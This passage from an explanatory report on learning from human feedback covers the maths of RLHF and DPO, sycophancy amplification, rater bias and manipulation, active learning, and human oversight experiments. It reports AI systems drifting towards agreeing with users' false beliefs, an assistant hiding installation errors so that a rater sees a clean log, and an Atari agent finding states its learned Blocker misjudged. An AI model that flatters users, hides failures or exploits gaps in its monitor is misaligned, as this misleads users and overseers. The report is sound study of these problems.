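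Engineers can't compute $\pi_\beta$ directly, because $Z$ is a sum over every possible answer. Reinforcement learning algorithms approximate it by sampling answers, scoring them and adjusting the policy a little at a time.

### DPO and best-of-N

Because the formula above expresses the reward in terms of the policy, engineers can leave out the reward model altogether. Rafailov and colleagues introduced this method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), in 2023. The unknown $\log Z$ is the same for both answers to a prompt, so it cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. Substituting the result into the Bradley–Terry loss gives a loss for the policy itself:

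$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\log \sigma\left(\frac{1}{\beta}\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_c)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y_c)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_r)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y_r)}\right]\right)$$

Papers on DPO usually write $\beta$ where this formula has $1/\beta$. Training makes the chosen answer more likely relative to the rejected one, using the starting model as the baseline. With unlimited data and a flexible enough policy, DPO reaches the same $\pi_\beta$ as reinforcement learning. It also inherits any fault in the raters' choices, because the policy's probabilities still define an implicit reward.

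Best-of-N keeps the reward model but leaves the policy's parameters alone. The system draws $N$ answers from the starting model, scores them and returns the one with the highest score. Let $U(y)$ be the share of the starting model's answers that score no higher than $y$. If ties are negligible, the chance of returning $y$ is

$$\pi_N(y) = N\,\pi_{\text{start}}(y)\,U(y)^{N-1}$$

Here $N$ plays the role of $\beta$, but only the ranking of the answers matters, so the highest-scoring answer is returned whether its margin is 0.01 or 10.

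### When training amplifies a behaviour

Suppose a man tells the home-care assistant that he will take two tablets tomorrow, because a double dose always makes up for a missed one. The starting model endorses this false belief 20% of the time. Suppose also that the reward model scores endorsing answers 1 point higher than correcting ones, and that nothing else affects the score. The odds of an endorsement start at 1 to 4, and training multiplies them by $e^\beta$, so the rate of endorsement rises to about 40% at $\beta = 1$ and 83% at $\beta = 3$.

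Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove a general version. Let $g(y)$ be 1 if an answer shows some behaviour, such as endorsing a user's false belief, and 0 otherwise. Then

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\beta}[g] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{start}}}[g] = \frac{1}{Z}\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\text{start}}}\big(g,\; e^{\beta r}\big)$$

The left side is the change in how often the behaviour occurs. It has the same sign as the covariance on the right, so training makes a behaviour more common exactly when, under the starting model, answers with the behaviour have a higher average $e^{\beta r}$ than answers without it. Best-of-N follows a similar rule, with $N\,U^{N-1}$ in place of $e^{\beta r}/Z$.

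If the starting model shows the behaviour with probability $p$, the change equals

$$\frac{p(1-p)}{Z}\,(m_1 - m_0)$$

where $m_1$ and $m_0$ are the average values of $e^{\beta r}$ with and without the behaviour. The factor $p(1-p)$ is close to zero if the starting model almost never endorses the false belief, which limits the effect. Had the assistant begun at 1% instead of 20%, it would have reached only about 17% at $\beta = 3$. A starting model that knows its facts and holds to them offers some protection against a flawed reward.

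For small $\beta$, the change is approximately $\beta\,p(1-p)$ times the gap in average reward between the two groups. Mild optimisation therefore increases agreement if agreement receives a higher reward on average.

However, average rewards are a poor guide to the effects of strong optimisation. Suppose that every endorsing answer earns 1 and nearly every correction earns 0, but one correction in a hundred is so clear and kind that it earns 5. Endorsements still have the higher average, 1 against 0.05. If they start as 20% of answers, their share rises to 27% at $\beta = 0.5$, but falls to about 22% at $\beta = 1$ and below 1% at $\beta = 2$, because the exceptional corrections come to dominate. Shapira and colleagues point out that a few endorsements with extreme scores could cause the opposite reversal. A company that tests its model after mild training could therefore misjudge both the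 size and the direction of the change under stronger training.

Best-of-N is more sensitive than reinforcement learning to small gaps in score. If every endorsement scored just 0.01 above every correction, reinforcement learning at $\beta = 3$ would barely move the endorsement rate from 20%. Best-of-16 would raise it to 97%, because it would return an endorsement unless all sixteen drafts were corrections.

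### How raters' choices create the gap

Shapira and colleagues trace the extra reward for agreement to pairs in which one answer endorses the user's belief and the other corrects it. If Bradley–Terry describes the raters exactly, the gap in mean reward equals the average, over all such pairs, of the log-odds $\log\frac{P}{1-P}$, where $P$ is the probability that raters prefer the endorsement. In the example, raters who choose the endorsement 73% of the time would produce the gap of 1. With these raters, an assistant that starts at 20% agreement reaches 83% at $\beta = 3$.

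Mild training can reduce agreement even when raters prefer it in most comparisons. Suppose that nine in ten endorsements beat a correction 60% of the time, while the tenth recommends something so dangerous that it wins only 2% of the time. Agreement then wins about 54% of comparisons, but its average log-odds of winning are slightly below zero because heavy defeats affect the average more than narrow wins do, so mild training would reduce agreement slightly.

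If the Bradley–Terry model doesn't fit the raters exactly, the conclusion holds only when the raters' bias is large compared with the error of the fit. Shapira and colleagues construct a case with four answers in which the raters' log-odds favour agreement but the fitted reward favours correction.

The bias they describe favours agreement with the user, whichever side of a debate the user takes. Raters who like supportive answers may reward the assistant for agreeing both with a patient who distrusts statins and with one who wants them for everyone, so a dataset that covers both sides equally can still teach agreement. Another possible cause is that the rater shares the user's misconception. This leads Shapira and colleagues to conjecture that models become more sycophantic if the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers. They did not test this, but if it is true, it would matter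 for any product trained on its own users' ratings, such as the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in 2025.

### A penalty for agreement

Engineers could stop the amplification by subtracting a penalty $\lambda$ from the reward of any answer that endorses a false belief. Shapira and colleagues calculate the smallest penalty that works:

$$\lambda = \max\left\{0,\; \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{m_1}{m_0}\right\}$$

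In the example $m_1/m_0 = e^\beta$, so $\lambda = 1$ and the penalty exactly cancels the extra reward. The resulting policy is the closest to ordinary RLHF, in KL divergence, of all policies that endorse the false belief no more often than the starting model did. It still endorses the belief 20% of the time, because the penalty removes only the increase that training would have caused. Training still shifts probability from worse corrections to better ones, as in ordinary RLHF.

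Applying the penalty requires knowing which prompts contain a false belief and which answers endorse it. A flattering answer can endorse a belief through emphasis without stating anything false, and a policy trained against an imperfect detector may learn to agree in ways the detector misses. Shapira and colleagues did not train a model with their penalty, but they cite Papadatos and Freedman (2024), who subtracted a measure of agreement from the reward and found less sycophancy under best-of-N. No one has yet tested whether the minimal version preserves more of the benefits of preference training than a cruder penalty.

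### Tests on public reward models

Shapira and colleagues tested how often real reward models favour agreement, using factual questions to which a user had added a wrong suggestion or a challenge such as "Are you sure?" For each prompt, they instructed a language model to write 64 answers that sided with the user and 64 that put accuracy first. Three public reward models, all trained on human preferences, then scored the answers.

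On roughly 30–40% of prompts, the agreeing answers had the higher average score. The share was similar for all three reward models, although the largest had more than ten times as many parameters as the smallest. Corrections scored higher on the remaining prompts, so these reward models had not learned a general rule that agreement is good. The instructions may also have affected the results, because answers written to support the user could be warmer or more confident, and the reward models may have scored that style.

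The researchers then applied best-of-N to a different language model. As $N$ grew, agreement rose on the prompts where the reward favoured it and fell on the others. The theorem predicts this, and a different result would have been surprising because the same reward model both sorted the prompts and picked the answers. But the test does show that a tilt measured on answers written to instructions also appears in answers that a model gives without those instructions. A version of that model trained with reinforcement learning was also more sycophantic than its starting model.

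### When raters want different things

The discussion so far has treated raters as one person with slightly inconsistent taste. In practice, a company pools choices from many people, and the reward model is trained without a record of who made which choice. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects the choices but is missing from the model's inputs, such as a rater's identity, her mood or the instructions she received.

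They illustrate the danger with an assistant that helps students apply to college. Most of its users come from richer families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. To add numbers, suppose that 80% of raters find the information a slight nuisance, worth −1 to them, while for the other 20% it determines whether they can afford college and is worth 20. The average value of including it is $0.8 \times (-1) + 0.2 \times 20 = 3.2$, so the assistant should include it. But raters choose the answer without it 80% of the time, and Bradley–Terry gives the information a reward of about −1.4 relative to leaving it out. If the starting model mentioned the grant half the time, the trained model would mention it 1.5% of the time at $\beta = 3$. The result would be the same even if the grant were worth 2,000 to the minority, because a choice records only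 which answer a person prefers, not how strongly.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the fitted rewards rank options by their Borda count, the average share of raters who prefer an option to each of the alternatives. With more than two options, this ranking can differ from a majority vote. Suppose three of five raters rank three drafts A, B, C, and the other two rank them B, C, A. A majority prefers A to each of the other drafts, but B has the highest Borda count, 70% to A's 60%.

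| Draft | Preferred to A | Preferred to B | Preferred to C | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

Draft B gets the highest reward, although a majority prefers A to it. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, a 2026 paper on voting and machine learning, lists this as a known weakness of Borda counting, which can pass over an option that beats every other head to head. If the engineers had left out draft C, A would have won, so the choice of drafts to compare also affects the result. The theorem assumes that raters see every pair equally often, and an uneven mix of pairs could change the ranking again.

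If hidden context adds the same kind of random noise to every option, as careless mistakes might, the fitted rewards still rank options by their average value to raters. But Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover that ranking from comparisons alone. To recover it, companies would have to ask raters how much an answer matters to them, or at least record who the raters are. The researchers acknowledge that giving more weight to strong feelings is risky, because the people with the most extreme preferences may want something dangerous.

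The researchers propose a reward model that outputs a range of possible scores for each answer, so that engineers can see where raters probably disagree. They tested it on a dataset in which raters judged some comparisons by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. An ordinary reward model trained on the mixture preferred the harmful answer on 25% of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. Scoring answers by the low end of their range cut this to 13%, while accuracy at predicting which answer raters found more helpful fell only from 68% to 66%. The researchers did not train a chatbot with this scoring.

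### Raters who misreport

Raters who understand how a company combines their choices can gain by misreporting them. In the example above, if the three raters who prefer draft A pretended to rank B last, B's Borda count would fall from 70% to 40%, and A would win with 60%.

Raters can still gain by misreporting their preferences when each rater's choices are kept separate. In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) study methods that fit a reward function to each rater and then look for the policy with the highest average reward. One of their examples has two raters. Suppose the first cares only about brevity and the second only about warmth. One answer scores ½ on both qualities, and another scores ¾ on brevity and 0 on warmth. If both raters are honest, the first answer wins with a total value of 1 against ¾. If the first rater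 pretends to dislike warmth as much as he likes brevity, his reported value for the first answer falls to zero, and the second answer wins with a reported total of ¾ against ½. By their true preferences, he gains ¼ and the other rater loses ½.

In the worst case, a single rater who misreports their preferences can make the result almost arbitrarily bad for the group. A method is strategyproof if no rater can ever gain by misreporting. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that with $k$ raters, any strategyproof method achieves at most $1/k$ of the best possible average value in the worst case, however much data it has. With ten raters, a guarantee against manipulation could therefore mean losing 90% of the value. The proof builds on a 1970s theorem about elections, which shows that a strategyproof voting rule must either follow one fixed voter or choose between two fixed candidates.

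The limit is less severe under extra assumptions. Kleine Buening and colleagues propose taking the median of the raters' estimated weights for each quality, instead of the average. A rater who already puts more weight on brevity than the median rater can't move the median by exaggerating. To allow for errors in the estimates, their method chooses the policy with the best worst case. The most a rater can gain by misreporting shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of comparisons per rater, and the policy approaches the best one as raters and comparisons increase. The guarantee requires rewards that are weighted sums of known qualities, and policies that can combine those qualities in any proportion. Being brief often means being less thorough, so the second condition may not hold in practice.

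These results are theoretical and include no data from raters. They show what a determined rater could do, but a paid rater who never learns what the company did with her choices has little reason or opportunity to try. The risk seems greater where an organised group of users can rate a public product.

### Raters who see only part of what happened

An honest rater with perfect judgement can still reward the wrong thing if she can't see everything the system did. The problem grows as assistants use software and websites in the background while the rater reads a summary or log.

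Lang and colleagues describe an assistant that installs software and can add a command that hides error messages. The rater sees only the log. Suppose that a failed installation is worth −5, a failed installation with hidden errors is worth −6 because the user doesn't learn of the problem, and doing nothing is worth 0. When the log shows no errors, the rater has to guess whether the assistant hid a failure. If she gives that a probability of $q$, she values the result at $-6q$ on average, compared with −5 for a visible error. Hiding the error therefore earns more reward, and training favours it, unless $q$ is above 5/6 (about 83%).

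Lang and colleagues give a general result for cases where the same events always produce the same observations. Training then maximises the value that a rater would expect after seeing those observations. If a policy is best by the rater's estimate but not in reality, it must show at least one of two faults when compared with a truly best policy that doesn't look best to her. Under deceptive inflation, the rater overestimates the policy more than she would the truly best one, and it looks better to her. Under overjustification, the policy does worse in reality than the truly best one, but the rater underestimates it less. An example is an assistant that fills the log with unwanted details to prove to a suspicious rater that it did the work.

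A policy is deceptive in this sense if it systematically creates false beliefs because doing so earned reward, whether or not it intends to deceive. The same analysis covers DPO, which learns from the same choices. Hiring more raters wouldn't help if they all read the same log and interpret it the same way. Lang and colleagues also cite experiments from 2024 in which misleading behaviour emerged when evaluators had partial information or too little time.

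If engineers knew what raters believe when they see each log, they could correct for those beliefs in training. Lang and colleagues tested this correction in four small simulated cases with an artificial rater. Ordinary training never found the best policy, while the corrected version found it in three cases, one of them by luck according to the researchers. Even a perfect account of the rater's beliefs can be too little to work out all her preferences. For example, a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant had switched off error messages, so her choices can't reveal how she values those two outcomes separately. Engineers would have to show her more of what happened, perhaps for a sample of cases if full review is impractical.

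### How close real training comes to the theory

The amplification formula holds for any reward, including a verifiable one such as a unit test, where Shapira and colleagues would treat a tilt towards bad behaviour as a fault in the test. But the formula describes the exact optimum $\pi_\beta$, and real training stops short of it. The best-of-N formula needs no such idealisation, because the system actually does draw N answers and pick one.

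The theorems about what a reward model learns from biased or divided raters assume unlimited comparisons and a model that can assign any score to any answer. A real reward model has to generalise from limited data, which can weaken a bias or spread it to answers that no rater saw. The result about partial observation concerns policies that are optimal for the learned reward, so a partly optimised policy may show neither fault. Neither more data nor better optimisation would remove the $1/k$ limit on strategyproof methods.

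The idealised optimum also treats every prompt separately, although in a neural network all prompts share the same parameters. Rewarding an assistant for agreeing with people about films could therefore make it agree with them more about tablets too, and the formula for $\pi_\beta$ can't predict by how much.

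## Experiments in which people label and correct

In experiments on real data, active learning saves far fewer labels than in the best theoretical cases, and engineers can rarely tell in advance whether it will save any.

### Active learning against random sampling

Researchers usually test active learning on a dataset that people have already labelled. They hide the labels, let the algorithm request some of them, and compare the resulting model with one trained on the same number of randomly chosen examples.

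Lowell, Lipton and Wallace (2018) ran this test on six datasets in *Practical Obstacles to Deploying Active Learning*. Four contained short texts to classify, such as film reviews, and two contained news and other text in which a model had to tag names. The researchers tried three ways of choosing questions and measured performance after the algorithm had requested labels for 10% and then 20% of the pool.

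For text classification, active learning beat random sampling in 60.9% of cases, but the gains were mostly small and some of the losses were larger. On a set of questions sorted by topic, one neural network reached 70.9% accuracy with a random tenth of the pool but only 62.8% when a committee of networks chose the tenth. At 20% of the pool, a different selection method gave the same network 79.8%, compared with 76.1% for random sampling. At least one selection method beat random sampling in three-quarters of the combinations of model, dataset and budget, but a company has to choose its method beforehand, and checking that choice would require the large random sample that active learning is meant to avoid.

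Companies also tend to keep labelled data for longer than they keep any one model. When one model chose the examples and a different one trained on them, the second model did better than it did with random examples in only 37.5% of the text-classification cases. On film reviews, a network scored 67.2% with random examples and 65.1% with examples that an older type of classifier had chosen. If the home-care company replaced its assistant's model every year, labels chosen for the first model could be worse than random ones for the next. In name tagging, the chosen examples gave small but consistent gains, which carried over to the second model.

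Karamcheti, Krishna and colleagues (2021), in *Mind Your Outliers!*, looked for the cause of such failures in a harder task, answering questions about pictures. They tried eight selection methods with five models on four datasets, with pools of 4,000 to 900,000 questions. The models started with labels for 5% to 50% of the pool, and each round of requests added another 10%. Overall, the methods did no better than random sampling and sometimes worse.

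The algorithms kept selecting questions that the models couldn't learn to answer. Some required reading words in the picture, and others required outside knowledge, such as "What does the symbol on the blanket mean?" A model stays uncertain about such questions however many labels it gets, so an algorithm that selects for uncertainty keeps choosing them. When Karamcheti and colleagues removed these groups of questions from the pool, active learning became more efficient. The home-care assistant could run into the same problem with messages whose correct answer depends on kidney results it never receives. The pharmacist would then spend her time labeling messages that the assistant couldn't learn to answer correctly.

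Results from 2026 are still mixed. In *Learning Without Training* (2026), a model that chose 51 documents for labelling reached 87.3% accuracy, against an average of 70.2% over ten random selections of the same size. On a second dataset, 261 chosen labels gave 97.1% and random ones 87.5%. The same procedure turned both the chosen and the random labels into predictions, so the choice of examples probably explains the difference. *Gradient-Discrepancy Acquisition for Pool-Based Active Learning* (2026) reports that random sampling did worse than the other methods on a dataset of tables, while all methods performed similarly on a set of photographs. Abbas, Abbas and Adhikari (2026), in *Training-Free Human-in-the-Loop Anomaly Detection via Memory Bank Correction*, found that the order of review made no statistically detectable difference on any of 15 kinds of factory product. Their simulated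 reviewer worked through all the available errors whatever the order, so a better order could not improve the result.

*Active Learning for Biodiversity Monitoring* (2026), a review, lists conditions under which active learning may only match random selection or do worse. These include having very few labels at the start, requesting labels in large batches, and using the model on data unlike the pool from which examples were selected. The review also cites a finding that the reported performance of random sampling varies by up to 13% between studies that use the same dataset and settings. A gain of two points over a single random run is therefore weak evidence that active learning helps.

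Whether active learning appears to beat random sampling can also depend on how researchers measure error. *Stream-Based Active Learning with Cooperative Neural Networks for Data-Efficient Partial Inverse Design* (2026), a study of car window seals, reports that active learning needed 15,000 labels to explain 96% of the variation in the data, while random sampling needed 30,000. But the most efficient actively trained model, with about 76,000 labels, had a larger average error (0.0628) than one trained on 60,000 random labels (0.0503). Active learning had reduced the large errors without reducing the typical one. That may be a good trade where only large errors do harm, but a company that looked only at the average would think active learning had failed.

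### Training on the spread of answers

Most datasets store one label per example, even if several people answered and disagreed. Suppose seven of ten pharmacists call a patient's message routine and three would refer him to a doctor. A majority vote records "routine" and discards the disagreement. Engineers can instead keep the whole spread as a soft label. If $q_k$ is the share of people who gave answer $k$ and $p_\theta(k \mid x)$ is the model's probability for that answer, training lowers

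$$-\sum_k q_k \log p_\theta(k \mid x)$$

This loss is smallest when the model's probabilities equal the shares of people who chose each label. In the example, a model that gives "routine" a probability of 0.7 has a loss of 0.61, and one that gives it 0.99 has a loss of 1.39. With the majority label alone, the second model would have the lower loss (0.01 against 0.36), so training would push a model to be more certain than the pharmacists were.

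Joshua Peterson and colleagues tested soft labels in *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust* (2019). They collected many people's answers for each image in part of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten categories, and continued training several image classifiers on the spread of answers for each image. The classifiers' uncertainty then matched people's more closely, and they did better on unfamiliar images and against adversarial attacks, which are small changes to an image designed to fool a model.

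To test whether any softening of the labels would make the models less overconfident, the researchers also gave every image in a category the same soft label, the average spread of people's answers for that category. In another version, they drew one of people's answers for an image at random each time the image came up in training. On average this produces the same loss as the soft label, so a company that has already collected several answers per example could train on each answer separately at no extra labelling cost.

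Soft labels treat disagreement as information about the example, whereas Dawid and Skene's method treats it as error by the raters. The better choice depends on where the disagreement comes from. A blurry photograph of an animal may be best labeled 60% "cat" and 40% "dog". But if seven of ten pharmacists learned the wrong rule from the same leaflet, a soft label teaches the model to give the wrong answer 70% of the time.

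### Corrections without retraining

Abbas and colleagues studied a way to correct a model immediately, without retraining it. Their defect detector stores the visual features of small patches from images of good products. It flags a new image if the features of any patch are too far from all those stored. When a reviewer says a flagged product is normal, the software adds patches from its image to the memory.

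When the memory was built from only ten images of good products, the corrections closed a median of 66% of the gap between it and a memory built from the full training set. Detection improved significantly in 12 of 15 product categories and got significantly worse in none. The whole benefit came from correcting false alarms. When the reviewer pointed out a missed defect, the software removed nearby patches from the memory, which had almost no effect.

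With larger memories, some corrections did harm. On toothbrushes, an average of about 13 reviews raised the detector's score from 0.826 to 0.972, where 1 means perfect separation of good and defective items, but the same procedure made detection worse in several categories that the memory already covered well. Adding only patches that differed enough from those in the memory prevented most of the harm, but the toothbrush score then rose only to 0.927.

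They measured all of this on images the reviewer never saw. Scores on the corrected images would have risen towards 1, because the detector had memorised them.

### Correcting the reasons for an answer

A model can give the right answer for a bad reason. Suppose most of the home-care company's training messages that needed a doctor came from one clinic, whose web form adds a line at the top of each message. The assistant might learn to refer any message with that line to a doctor. Its answers on the training examples would usually be right, so correcting wrong answers would do little to reveal the problem.

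Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2026) describe explanatory interactive learning in *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters*. The system shows which parts of the input led to its answer, and the person corrects both the answer and the explanation. In the example, the software would highlight the clinic's line and the pharmacist would mark it as irrelevant.

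Engineers can enforce her mark with a penalty. Let $m_j$ be 1 for each part of the input that she marked and 0 elsewhere. Training then lowers

$$\ell\big(f_\theta(x), y\big) + \lambda \sum_j m_j \left(\frac{\partial f_\theta(x)}{\partial x_j}\right)^2$$

The derivative measures how much the output would change if part $j$ of the input changed slightly. The penalty pushes the derivative towards zero in the marked places, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly. The correction can still fail if the model relies on something that tends to appear with the clinic's line, such as the clinic's usual greeting. Another method creates extra examples in which the irrelevant part varies and the label stays the same. Honeycutt and colleagues cite work in which such examples improved both accuracy and explanations compared with ordinary active learning.

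In *Explainable Human-in-the-Loop Segmentation via Critic Feedback Signals*, Shaeri, Woo and colleagues (2025) tried to correct the reasons behind a model's decisions in image segmentation. Their main dataset has 480 wide-angle images from 80 environmental monitoring sites. Models often mistook blue surfaces for sky or missed sky behind branches. In their tool, a person sees where the model is uncertain or seems to rely on colour, selects a whole region with one click and gives it the right category. The software then looks for similar regions in other images and applies the same correction.

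The table shows accuracy before and after for three models, on their own images and on two public datasets. Accuracy is the area where the predicted and true regions overlap divided by the area that either covers, averaged over categories.

| Model | Monitoring sites | ADE20K (mixed scenes) | Cityscapes (streets) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SegFormer | 59.7% → 68.5% | 48.6% → 51.3% | 74.2% → 77.0% |
| SAM | 56.2% → 65.0% | 44.8% → 47.1% | 71.5% → 73.9% |
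| Mask2Former | 61.4% → 69.3% | 50.5% → 52.9% | 76.1% → 78.4% |

Correcting an image took 24 seconds, compared with 95 seconds to label every pixel by hand and 54 seconds with an older click-based tool. Once people had corrected 50 images, the software applied 62% of edits automatically. Only 12 people took part, and half were computer vision specialists, so the timings may not apply to ordinary raters.

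It's less clear that the models learned better reasons. Shaeri and colleagues' loss function puts extra weight on corrected pixels and similar pixels elsewhere, but doesn't penalise relying on colour. In effect, people supplied more labels where the models went wrong. These labels could still change what a model relies on, since it can learn from enough labelled blue buildings that blue doesn't always mean sky. When the researchers deliberately trained models to associate blue with sky, their method cut the errors on blue buildings by 41%. But the table compares the accuracy of corrected models only with that of uncorrected ones. Comparing corrected models with models trained on the same number of ordinary labels would show how much the focus on reasons added.

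### Blocking dangerous actions

When a system takes actions, a person may have to correct an action before it takes effect. In *Trial without Error* (2017), Saunders, Sastry and colleagues asked whether an agent could learn by trial and error without ever making a catastrophic mistake. They defined one catastrophe in each of three Atari games: moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen in Pong, shooting one's own barriers in Space Invaders, and losing a life on the first level in Road Runner.

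During the first four and a half hours of training, one researcher watched every frame of a slowed-down game. If the agent was about to cause a catastrophe, the researcher replaced its action with a safe one and the agent received a penalty. The software recorded every situation, the proposed action and whether the researcher had blocked it. The team used these records to train a "Blocker", a neural network that imitates the researcher's decisions. They set its threshold to block too much rather than too little. The Blocker then took over the oversight for 12 to 24 hours, with the game running at full speed.

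Without oversight, agents caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. When a person and then the Blocker oversaw them, the agents caused none in Pong or Space Invaders and still learned to play well. The Pong Blocker also worked on agents it had not been trained on, including one the researchers had trained to seek out the forbidden zone.

Other agents received a large penalty for each catastrophe, but nothing blocked them. They caused far fewer catastrophes than agents without oversight but never stopped entirely. In Pong, the researchers traced this to forgetting. As an agent learns to avoid the zone, it has fewer recent examples of what happens there, and further training can erase what it learned. Even after an agent had mastered the game, its probability of choosing a catastrophic action sometimes rose as high as 30%. When the researchers turned off learning and made the agent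 always take its top choice, it no longer attempted catastrophic actions.

Road Runner was harder because an agent can score more by dying at the right moment and replaying part of the first level than by moving on to the second. An early Blocker prevented the usual version of this trick. After 16 million frames, the agent learned to run along the top of the screen and wait for the Coyote in the corner. The Blocker didn't classify this unusual position as dangerous, and the death rate climbed almost to that of an agent with no oversight. Much the same happens when a policy exploits errors in a reward model, because in both cases training finds situations where the learned model's judgements differ from those of the person it replaces.

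The researchers then spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the 20,000 labelled frames and retrained the Blocker. Deaths per frame fell from 0.002 to 0.0001, compared with 0.005 without oversight, so a few wrong labels had made a large difference.

Saunders and colleagues also worked out how much human time the method needs:

$$C = t \times \rho \times N_{\text{cat}}$$

Here $t$ is the time a person takes per observation, $N_{\text{cat}}$ is the number of catastrophic examples the Blocker needs, and $\rho$ is the number of observations the person sees for each catastrophic one. In Pong these were 0.8 seconds, 120 and 166, which gives about 4.4 hours. Once the agent had learned to avoid the zone, $\rho$ rose to about 100,000. If $\rho$ had been that high from the start, collecting 120 examples would have taken about 110 days. A safer agent therefore takes longer to supervise in this way,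 because catastrophic examples are rarer.

Other games would take longer to supervise. In Montezuma's Revenge, an agent might need 100 million frames to reach every room where it could fall from a ledge, and a person would need at least a year to watch them all. The researchers suggest using agents that look for catastrophes early, or calling the person only in unfamiliar situations. The second idea works only if the software never classifies a new danger as familiar.

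All three catastrophes were also easy to avoid at the last moment, so the overseers needed to see that one was about to happen but didn't need any skill at the game. If a home-care assistant's bad question early in a conversation led to bad advice ten messages later, a reviewer would have to recognise the danger much sooner.

### Taking over from a robot

People who train physical robots often take control when something goes wrong. *UniIntervene++* (2026) reviews several ways of learning from these takeovers. Some build on DAgger, which collects labels for the situations the learner reaches. In HG-DAgger the supervisor decides when to take over, while ThriftyDAgger bases the decision on how new and risky a situation is.

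Imitating the operator's moves makes sense only if those moves are good. RLIF, another method in the review, instead treats the start of a takeover as a negative reward, so the operator has to recognise trouble but doesn't need to know the best way out of it. HIL-SERL stores the corrective moves with both the human demonstrations and the robot's own experience, so the same takeover can serve as an example to follow and as data for reinforcement learning.

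These methods still generally require someone to watch the robot, decide when to step in and steer it out of trouble. *UniIntervene++* gives all three jobs to a second learned agent, which trains alongside the robot's policy, and keeps a human operator as a backup. This could greatly reduce the attention required from people. But the second agent is a learned substitute for a person, like the Blocker in Road Runner. The robot's policy might reach situations that this agent handles badly, so keeping the human operator seems sensible.

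### Whether people can tell that their feedback helped

*Assessing Policy Updates* (Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat, 2025) tested whether people can reliably see if a correction improved a system, which would let them reject bad updates themselves. Each of 280 people recruited online watched an agent collect coloured balls and avoid lava on a grid, and corrected its moves. The software then offered the agent that agreed best with those corrections, from a small set the researchers had trained beforehand. This happened five times, and the researchers told everyone that an update could make the agent worse.

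The updates often failed to help. In a group that received every update automatically, the agent improved 74% of the time on the board where the person had corrected it, but only 65% of the time across 18 boards.

Participants in the other groups saw the old and new agents side by side and chose between them. When an update was harmful overall, people who watched both agents on the original board chose the better one only 42% of the time, which is worse than chance. People who saw a board on which the two agents' scores differed most were right 73% of the time. However, participants rated the original board higher for showing how their feedback had changed the agent, even though it was a poor guide to whether the change was good.

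The more useful demonstration would be hard to reproduce in practice because the researchers used the task's exact scoring rule to find the board with the largest difference in score. A company with such a rule could test updates automatically and wouldn't need people's opinions. Without one, it could look for situations where the two versions act differently, but many of those differences might not matter.

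Honeycutt and colleagues studied people's impressions of simulated systems that were right 80% of the time in every round, whatever feedback people gave. In the first experiment, 107 people reviewed a system that drew boxes around faces in photographs. Some only marked each result as right or wrong, while others also fixed the boxes. On average, participants thought the system was less accurate in the third round than in the first.

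In two further experiments, with 144 online workers and 94 students, the system decided whether a passage came from a history or a computer science textbook. Participants thought it became more accurate over time, even when they gave no feedback that could change the system, so believing that their own corrections were working can't explain the whole effect. In the face experiment, telling people that the system was learning from them made no significant difference.

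According to the paper's abstract, giving feedback on the face task lowered people's trust and their estimates of accuracy. Neither effect was statistically significant in the new experiment, although an earlier study by the same group had found significant effects. People who fixed the boxes did report that the system had changed for the worse, compared with those who only marked results as right or wrong.

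Honeycutt and colleagues suspect that people remember obvious mistakes, such as a box around something that isn't a face. With the texts, people could also judge which words mattered most, which is partly a matter of opinion, and they may have gradually come to accept the system's reasoning. This explanation is plausible but untested, since the two tasks also differed in material and length. Whatever the explanation, if a pharmacist feels that the assistant has improved since she corrected it, her impression is weak evidence that it has. The company would learn more by testing both versions on questions that neither was trained on.

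### What short laboratory tasks leave untested

Participants in these user studies spent about 11 to 25 minutes on the task. Even the overseers in *Trial without Error* worked for only half a day. A rater who labels messages for months may become tired or bored, or gradually change her standards, and these experiments were too short to measure how much that would affect a model.

The researchers also left out careless participants. Solomon and colleagues excluded 28 of their 308 recruits for giving no relevant corrections or failing an attention check. Honeycutt and colleagues dropped anyone who accurately judged fewer than 75% of the system's correct answers or fewer than 75% of its errors. Excluding these people makes conditions easier to compare, but in a real project their answers would go into training unless someone noticed.

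The active learning experiments avoided the problem by using stored labels, so they can't show whether the questions an algorithm selects are also the ones people find hardest to answer correctly, as theory suggests they often are. Abbas and colleagues also simulated their reviewer, and they warn that mistakes would do the most harm when the detector has seen only a few good products.

In Solomon and colleagues' study, corrections only selected among finished agents and didn't change a network's parameters. Changing parameters to fix one behaviour can disturb another that nobody is monitoring. These side effects could add up over dozens of updates, and five rounds of choosing among finished agents would not reveal them.

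## Experiments in which people choose or edit the form of a model

Training data rarely fully determine how a model behaves. Engineers can train several models that score equally well on held-out examples but behave differently on new cases. Whoever chooses among them, or limits what a model may learn, decides behaviour that the data do not determine.

### Many models fit the same data

Suppose forecasters fit a simple model to the first weeks of an epidemic. The model has two unknowns, the rate $b$ at which an infected person infects others and the number of days $D$ for which that person stays infectious. While almost everyone is still susceptible, infections grow at the rate $b - 1/D$, and this rate is all the forecasters can learn from early case counts. The rate is 0.2 per day both when $b = 0.3$ and $D = 10$ and when $b = 0.7$ and $D = 2$. But the model predicts that 30% of the population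 will be ill at the peak with the first pair of values, and less than 5% with the second.

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) ran a simulation of this kind in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. The peaks differed by orders of magnitude, depending only on where the search for $D$ began. The paper calls a training process underspecified if it can return many models with about the same error on held-out data.

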